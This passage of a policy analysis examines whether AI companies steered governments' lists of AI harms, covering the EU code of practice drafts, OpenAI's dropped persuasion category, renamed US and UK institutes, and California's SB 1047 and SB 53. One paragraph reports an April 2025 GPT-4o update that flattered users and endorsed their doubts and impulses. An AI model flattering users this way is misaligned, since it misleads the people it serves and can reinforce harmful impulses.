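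The Forum also states that it does not lobby. This limit is voluntary, since American tax law lets a 501(c)(6) organisation lobby. Outsiders can check the claim, because organisations that lobby Congress beyond a modest amount must register and report their spending, and there is no good reason to doubt it. But it offers limited reassurance, since the member companies do their own lobbying.

An organization can affect what a law requires without ever meeting a legislator, because laws often leave the details to standards. Anderljung and colleagues point out that since the 1980s the European Union has written broad safety requirements for products and relied on technical standards to specify them, and that members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base domestic rules on international standards where they can. AI rules already rely on outside standards and practices. SB 53 requires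 a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The European code asks signatories to use at least the state of the art in most cases.

A company deciding whether its model gives "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon has to set its own threshold, because the statute contains no test, score or list of questions. If anyone challenges the threshold, the natural defence is that competitors do the same and the Forum's report describes the method. Such reports now exist for biology and cyberattacks. Companies have much less to cite for harmful manipulation and nothing comparable for compulsive use, so a regulator who wanted to act on either would first have to work out how to measure it. The Forum can influence priorities in this way without lobbying officials.

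SB 53 limits this power by putting national and international standards alongside those of industry, so NIST or an international body could displace the Forum's methods by publishing better ones. Another limit is a 2023 paper with co-authors from the companies, in which Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards to come from a process that included at least ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. The Forum says it works with civil society and academia, but only its members have seats on the board.

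## Harms that were removed or made optional

The Frontier Model Forum was free to narrow its own agenda, but showing that industry narrowed a government's list takes more evidence. The best place to look is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because its drafters published each version and explained their changes.

### Discrimination, draft by draft

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how. The code's independent chairs published its first draft on 14 November 2024. The draft listed six such risks, including large-scale discrimination, according to *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

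Even at this stage, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, told the chairs that they had neglected proven threats to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, wrote in its comments on the same draft (*EU AI Act*) that it expected better-documented harms to get too few resources. The chairs' first list therefore already leaned towards catastrophic risks.

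The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" but narrowed it to risks from a model's "propensities", its built-in tendencies. Its two examples were widespread use in high-stakes automated decisions and discriminatory patterns that pass from one model into many products. It excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression. Companies that signed would have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation and loss of human oversight. They would only have to consider the risks on a separate list, which included privacy, surveillance and sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults.

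The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the chairs published on 11 March 2025, removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. It kept only "risk to non-discrimination", as one example in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A company had to take up a risk from that appendix only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

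Companies had to define levels of danger for each compulsory risk, including a level they considered unacceptable. The chairs made these levels optional for the other risks, citing feedback from stakeholders. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), outside assessors would have to check only the risks that the company had selected. If a company decided that discrimination did not qualify, the code did not require anyone else to question that decision.

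Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list, but its meaning changed. The December version covered large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, with election interference as an example. The March version was about distorting individuals' decisions, particularly over the course of a conversation, and its examples included large-scale fraud. It no longer mentioned election interference, and "risk to democratic processes" appeared in the optional appendix.

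### What Google and Microsoft asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which two campaign groups published in April 2025, is based on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Google and Microsoft had sent EU member states papers about the second draft, arguing in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks. Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in its own paper.

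This is the sequence of draft, objection and revision that the selection claim requires. The identical wording also shows that the companies took a joint position, whether they wrote it together or copied it from a trade association. The papers became public only through a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, but nothing in the drafts contradicts its account. The companies addressed governments, not the chairs, but the chairs met representatives of the member states and could have heard the objections from them.

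The companies also had better access to the chairs. More than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Only model developers were invited to special workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported list. Other participants sent in questions through an app, where colleagues could vote for them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

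Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. There is also a reasonable case for meeting separately with the companies that must carry out the rules. But sources told the campaigners that the other participants never received the promised workshop minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether discrimination came up or who raised it.

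The campaigners also examined the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, which led the group, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, and the think tank CEPS took membership fees from the largest technology companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. The ties are a good reason to ask for the summaries, but they are not evidence that a consultant altered one.

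Other evidence suggests that the chairs did not simply do what the companies wanted. The third draft still did not satisfy the industry. A writer for Project DisCo, an industry-backed site, complained afterwards that the drafting had gone off track. Hugging Face, which was on the list for the developers' workshops, criticised the draft from the other side. It objected in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the chairs had enshrined two of the most problematic risk categories while reducing transparency.

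The industry also resisted rules on external evaluation, according to a source at a non-profit, but the chairs held firm. CDT credited them with strengthening the duty to obtain an independent assessment before release. Companies won the dispute over whether to check for discrimination but lost this one, over how to check for catastrophe. A likely reason is that the chairs cared more about the testing.

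The chairs' backgrounds fit this explanation. The Commission chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the matter, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, had each co-written one of the two 2023 papers that brought dangerous-capability testing into policy. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, but Bengio and Anderljung also put their names to the whole safety section. People interested in dangerous capabilities could have given up the discrimination entry without much persuasion.

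### The drafters' reading of the law

The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to fit the AI Act's legal definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The chairs called some of the dropped risks serious, but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

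The argument has some merit. Simple scoring systems have produced discriminatory decisions for decades, so discrimination doesn't require an advanced model, while helping a novice make a pathogen probably does. The Act's Recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination, but a recital cannot override an article.

But the chairs had applied the same definition in the second draft, in December. They put "specific to high-impact capabilities" first among the considerations they said they had used to choose their list, which included discrimination. The Act did not change between December and March. Either the chairs decided they had misapplied the test, perhaps on legal advice from the AI Office, or outside comments led them to apply it more strictly. They received 336 responses to their survey on the second draft, but the published explanation does not connect the change to any of them.

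Manipulation is a difficult case for the strict reading, under which a risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. In a 2025 study of political messages, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the largest language models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. By that standard, written propaganda seems no more eligible than discrimination. The chairs may have been trying to address this with their new emphasis on long conversations, where stronger models might have a greater advantage.

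CDT also argued on the chairs' own terms, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. The research shows that a harm to rights can grow with a model's scale, but not that only the most advanced models cause it. CDT's better argument was that the makers of many products build on the same few models, so one model's bias can affect far more people than a single employer's software could.

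Politicians who had negotiated the Act also objected, writing on 25 March 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, to express "great concern". Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members of the European Parliament among the signatories. Supporters of the protest said the signatories also included the Parliament's lead negotiators and the Spanish presidency, which had represented the member states. Legislators' later statements do not bind a court, but it is hard to argue that the third draft reflected the legislators' intentions when so many of them denied it.

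Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's charity 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, also wrote to Virkkunen. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they quoted another reason from the chairs' side, that the code should make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". They replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in the chairs' explainer set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the chairs started from those frameworks, they could have left out discrimination without any lobbyist mentioning it. Of all the evidence on the code, this most strongly supports the view that industry affected the list, though more through published documents than private papers.

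People who feared catastrophe were on both sides of this dispute. The signatories included The Future Society, which also works on catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's business-friendly approach was disproportionately benefiting the largest technology companies.

### The final code

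Companies kept up the pressure to the end. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process was closing. On the risk list, however, the July 2025 text was somewhat better for the protesters than the March draft because it included a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights, though discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

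Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". The drafts support a more modest claim. The chairs narrowed the discrimination entry in December, removed it in March and partly reversed the removal in July. Companies must still look for such harms, but they decide whether what they find is a systemic risk. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis examines how overlapping terms in the definition of systemic risk, such as "high-impact" and "significant impact", leave room for confusion that developers might exploit.

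Most of the leading labs signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. Nearly all of the labs evidently accepted a compulsory list that left out discrimination, but nobody can say how many would have refused to sign if discrimination had stayed on it.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final code. The company's reasoning was similar to theirs.

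OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set four levels of danger for persuasion. A model reached "medium" if its writing was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above medium once safeguards were in place. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, so persuasion was then the category closest to restricting a release.

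OpenAI's persuasion category had begun to affect its business. In February 2025 the company withheld the model behind its "deep research" product from outside developers while it worked out how to assess the risk of AI changing people's beliefs. Two months later it removed the category, and in June it offered developers deep research models. These dates are consistent with a commercial motive but do not prove one, because the company could equally have concluded that its persuasion tests measured nothing useful.

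OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it judged that persuasion did not meet this definition. The company said it would instead address persuasion by forbidding the use of its products for political manipulation, investigating influence operations and supporting labels that show where content came from. The 2023 framework had used nearly the same standard, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, and OpenAI then thought that persuasion could meet it. The result also changed under the European code, though its test stayed much the same.

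Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Other specialists thought political persuasion should be handled by regulators and companies' usage rules. Both views can be right, because a lab cannot fix a country's politics but is the only party able to measure a model's persuasiveness before release.

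On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and withdrew the update within days. The company admitted that it had no pre-release test that specifically tracked such flattery. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem either, because it measured how well a model could change political beliefs. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on its chatbot to its standard safety tests, outside the framework for catastrophic risks.

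No outsider is known to have asked OpenAI to drop persuasion. Pressure from the European code brought the subject back into its framework documents.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. In February 2024 the institute described four areas of work: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

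Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly dropped bias as a focus. Kyle said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change. He was right in one respect, because its researchers went on to publish a very large study of how chatbots change political opinions. Bias had not been a big part of its published work before, so the announcement probably prevented future work on bias more than it ended existing work.

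On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services. The agreement shows that ministers wanted to do business with the lab, not that it asked for the change. The events of that week offer a better-documented explanation. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation in his speech there. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop the word "bias" whether or not any company asked. The advice that ministers received is not public.

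### Washington removes fairness

In the United States the change was openly ideological. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to the outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged work on discriminatory behaviour by models. In the new one, it dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked researchers to prioritise reducing ideological bias.

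In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, which the White House commitments of 2023 had cited as a model.

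Lutnick's examples closely match the standard list, except that loss of control is missing. A government following the labs' priorities would probably have included it, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put it in their own frameworks. The labs are also an unlikely source of the hostility to "woke" technology, which Republican politicians had been expressing about social media for years. The companies did benefit from the removal of fairness, because federal researchers might have criticised their products on that subject. But that benefit is not evidence that they asked for the change, and nobody has published a request for it from a frontier lab.

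The British and American changes therefore do little to show that industry selected the risks. They are good evidence for a rival explanation, that governments have their own reasons to focus on weapons and cyberattacks. They also show that a harm can be easy to remove once politicians see it as their opponents' issue.

### Whether other laws cover these harms

The chairs of the European code were not the only ones to say that other laws cover the harms left out. This argument has the same flaw everywhere. Countries already have laws against building biological weapons and breaking into computers, but nobody concludes that a frontier AI law can ignore those harms. The usual reason given is that criminal law applies to the attacker but not to the company that supplied the model. Discrimination law has much the same gap, because it applies to the employer who rejects an applicant but not to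 the developer of the model behind the decision.

CDT examined several gaps in Europe's laws. The AI Act's chapters on high-risk uses cover products but not the models inside them. If a software firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a large model, it must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it. Only public authorities and some private organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights.

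CDT perhaps understates what the firm can do, since the firm can test the tool's decisions and choose another model if they are biased. But to do that well, it needs to know how the model was trained and tested. Under the third draft, the model's developer had to document its measures for detecting bias but did not have to disclose them to the firm.

The other laws the chairs named are narrower. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeepers" and does not require such assessments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, but European regulators have said that whether it applies to a given model must be decided case by case. Europe's older equality laws, which the chairs did not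 mention, are the best support for their position. These laws prohibit discrimination at work on grounds such as race, sex, religion, disability and age, whatever software the employer uses. But a rejected applicant usually has to notice that something is wrong and produce facts that suggest discrimination, which is difficult when a model made the decision.

Timing was a more serious problem. The code's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Act's main high-risk rules were not due until 2 August 2026, so even on the original timetable the chairs were relying on protections that were not yet in force. When the final code came out, companies were pressing for a delay, and the Commission said there would be none "at this time", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

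Four months later, in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules and loosen parts of the GDPR. The package would delay or weaken two of the laws that the chairs had named as reasons for dropping discrimination. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates for the high-risk rules: December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Under that timetable the maker of a hiring tool would still have none of the Act's high-risk duties in late 2026, more than a year after the code took effect. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the package largely to lobbying by the big technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology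 companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

Some of the AI Act's rules took effect on time. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. A company that designed a chatbot to trap vulnerable users could fall under this ban, but a regulator would have to show that the product distorted behaviour and caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

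The reply is strongest in California, where a frontier law limited to catastrophe is easier to defend because the state is also regulating chatbots and hiring. Two weeks after signing SB 53, the governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks, and it lets injured people sue. State civil rights rules that took effect the same month confirmed that existing discrimination law covers employers' automated tools. But on the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the operator could show that they were not likely to cause certain harms.

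The reply is much weaker for Britain and the US federal government. British equality law still applies to decisions made with AI, but four months after the institute dropped bias as a subject, Parliament passed a data law that loosened the limits on fully automated decisions. In the United States, lawyers who challenge biased software often rely on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. The doctrine matters a great deal for AI because intent is hard to prove when the decision came from a statistical model. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine the lowest priority.

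## What AI companies asked governments for

The papers that Google and Microsoft sent to European governments concerned one harm in one code. The companies have a much longer record in the United States, where state legislators have written several bills around the standard list since 2024. If the labs had steered governments to that list for their own benefit, they should have welcomed those bills.

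### Studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, but did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts most often named agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), which includes private meetings and salon dinners. Influence over academics came up in 10 interviews, and control over what officials can learn about the technology in nine.

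Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, though most did not believe that industry had already captured US policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those three played it down. One said that developers had yet to turn AI into a successful business and were not currently trying to protect one. The other thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

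The interviews give critics of the standard list some support. A policy expert at a British think tank said companies used workshops and presentations to suggest to policymakers which harms were important. An AI ethics researcher said the focus on generated text and images had allowed police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored. But three interviewees reported that companies had pushed governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics claim. Rules on uses would cover hiring software and surveillance, whereas the standard list appears in rules on models. Labs have a reason to prefer rules on uses, because these put the duties on their customers.

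Wei worked at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. Readers who blame RAND for bringing the idea of AI catastrophe to Washington may suspect bias and want a second source. Birhane and colleagues are unlikely to share that bias, since they call industry influence an emergency.

Researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters. The articles were all published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France or the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that justified the influence, which they sorted into eleven kinds, none of them about catastrophic risk. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles,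 followed by complaints about red tape, in 15, and then appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race.

That absence counts against the critics, especially as the British summit met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. But the study's method could have missed some of the evidence the critics are looking for. The team recorded arguments that rationalise capture, and most of those it found were against regulation. An executive who asked for regulation because AI might kill everyone would not fit easily into that scheme. The team also filtered Reuters headlines with a list of words that included "OpenAI", "Google" and "Meta" but not "Anthropic", "safety" or "risk".

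The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 cases they identified no mechanism in common until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their counts are best read as a rough guide to what companies say in public.

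*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to control what regulators know, but private meetings leave no comparable record.

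Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used familiar beliefs about progress to make some kinds of regulation look unworkable or even anti-American. Even with mostly industry witnesses, the hearings covered more than catastrophic risks. One was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes.

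### The opposition to SB 1047

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's forerunner to SB 53, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic dangers and follow a written safety protocol. California lawmakers and advocates proposed dozens of AI bills in 2024, and none drew more disdain from large technology companies, founders and investors than SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

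Many people who had warned about catastrophe supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement (Fortune, 2024). Elon Musk, who owns the lab xAI, endorsed it in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and much of the rest of the industry opposed it. Altman had signed the extinction statement fifteen months before OpenAI opposed the bill.

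The industry objected mainly over liability, cost and open-source software. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned in a letter that vague language could "kill California tech". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Meta had the most at stake on open source because it gave away its Llama models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill would force developers to meet "standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

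A trade coalition came closest to the blame argument when it asked for a veto of the bill, in a request published by CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies. The coalition supported "holding bad actors accountable for their bad acts" and objected to what it called untenable liability for developers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that the companies' real worry was liability, because it was "alien to tech".

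In OpenAI's letter to Wiener of 21 August (OpenAI, 2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that CBRN risks were a matter of national security that federal agencies should manage. He said states could make rules on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Faced with a binding law on catastrophe, OpenAI was pointing legislators towards deployment harms, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep their attention on catastrophe. Days later it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, which did not pass.

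But the federal alternative was weak. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back the new US AI Safety Institute, give more researchers access to AI resources and improve AI education, but he mentioned no duty on a company with a dangerous model. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He exaggerated a little, since Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing rules on CBRN. Still, a company doesn't risk much by asking for federal rules when Congress is unlikely to pass any.

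### An argument about neglected harms

Kwon also said that OpenAI shared the concerns of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener, she called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes made without consent, environmental damage and job losses. Lofgren was using the critics' case against the standard list to oppose a bill that most of the labs also wanted to stop. Kwon quoted her on the danger to California's economy but left out the harms she thought the bill neglected.

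Wiener answered that about 30 other AI bills were still going through the legislature and that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them. If he was right, those companies were resisting laws on both kinds of harm, and the complaint about neglected harms was useful to them mainly as an argument against the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI. His own objections were closer to Lofgren's. He wrote that the bill was based only on a model's size and cost, and did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He added that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous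 30 days. Attention to catastrophic risk had evidently not crowded out other subjects in Sacramento that year.

Governor Gavin Newsom's published reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been his only ones. His veto message begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had earlier warned against chasing "a shiny object" and regulating too much. A year later he signed SB 53, which also ignores whether a system is used for hiring or policing. If his objection that SB 1047 ignored where AI is deployed had been decisive, he would have had reason to veto SB 53 too. The two bills differed more in what they required of companies.

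### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. In a letter to the Assembly on 23 July 2024, it wrote that AI could soon be capable of large-scale misuse or autonomous destruction, and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks (Anthropic, 2024). It offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of amendments.

The letter's main proposal was to replace enforcement before any harm occurs with deterrence. Developers would publish a safety plan and decide its contents themselves. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The letter argued that a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist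 from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse and so has a duty to try.

Anthropic was asking for a law under which a malicious user would not be a complete defence, which goes against the theory that labs talk about malicious users to escape blame. The proposal did favour companies in another way, because they would write their own plans and a court would examine a plan's quality only after a disaster.

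Two of the smaller amendments Anthropic wanted concerned the list of harms. One would have excluded military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and the other would have deleted what Anthropic called a vague catch-all category of harm. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It urged the state to keep a "laser focus on catastrophic risks" and not to use the bill for unrelated goals.

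These are the clearest requests from a frontier lab for a government to keep its list short. Their effect on deployment harms is harder to establish. The catch-all clause covered only grave harms to public safety comparable in severity to those listed, so it would not have applied to a biased hiring tool. The military exclusion better supports critics such as Whittaker, who complain that governments worry about terrorists using chatbots but overlook armies using targeting software. Anthropic said that a company should not be liable for authorised government use of force, and that military AI was best debated at the federal level.

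### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Legislators had adopted many of Anthropic's amendments before the veto. SB 53 was closer still to what the company had wanted.

| Anthropic's request on SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety plan and decide what goes in it | Large developers publish a framework and set their own thresholds |
| Enforcement before any harm is mostly about publishing the plan, following it and being honest | The state can fine a company up to $1 million for such failures |
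| 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | Normally 15 days |
| No new state agency to set standards | An existing emergency office receives the reports |
| Military and intelligence operations excluded | Lawful federal government activity excluded |
| No catch-all category of harm | A closed list |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the plan | Employees can also report a catastrophic danger |
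| Shared liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe | No such provision |

The resemblance doesn't prove that legislators worked from the letter. The governor's expert group came between the letter and the law, and other companies had made some of the same complaints. The EU's AI Act also uses 15 days as a general deadline for reporting serious incidents, and a state has little power to regulate federal military operations, whatever companies ask for. Still, the table is better evidence of a company's influence on a law than anything in the Frontier Model Forum's public record. Most of the influence was on the duties, while the list of dangers changed less. The liability provision, which could have cost Anthropic a great deal, is missing.

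A press release from the California State Senate said that SB 53 "codifies" the labs' voluntary commitments in order to create a level playing field. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues why a large company may want such a law. If the company already follows a practice, making it compulsory adds no new costs for that company, while its competitors have to catch up.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying it would prefer federal rules but that the development of powerful AI would continue without them. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go even further. He liked its distinction between large and small companies, because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

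OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. Accepting the EU code was a reasonable request, since the code is broader than SB 53. But accepting a federal agreement would have let developers replace public duties with a voluntary agreement to test models for national security risks. OpenAI also asked the state to spare small developers and start-ups, which a company trying to shut out newcomers would not do.

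### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act became milder in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the result but continued to ask for a federal law.

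Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The bill would protect developers that had published their safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 helps the critics' case more than any other position in this record, because the bill's list of catastrophes would have defined the harms a company did not have to pay for. That criticism applies to one lab and one bill. Anthropic opposed the bill, which shows that fear of catastrophe does not by itself lead a company to ask for immunity.

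The main dispute in Washington was over whether states could regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

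A moratorium would have stopped most new state rules, whether they dealt with chatbots, hiring software or bioweapons, so companies that backed it were not putting catastrophic risks ahead of other harms. Its supporters made the same arguments that Birhane and colleagues found in the news, about innovation, inconsistent rules and the race with China.

### Political spending

Much of the industry's money has gone to people who oppose regulation in general. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own committees. Birhane and colleagues say this spending is meant to promote "industry-friendly policies".

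One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Investors and an OpenAI executive, Brockman, were paying to defeat a politician because of a law based on the standard list of catastrophic risks. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than the letters Kwon signed.

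Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. The company also had a commercial interest in doing so, since it markets itself as the careful lab and a law requiring care would cost it less than it would cost some of its rivals. But its spending was consistent with its letters, which is not true of every company discussed here.

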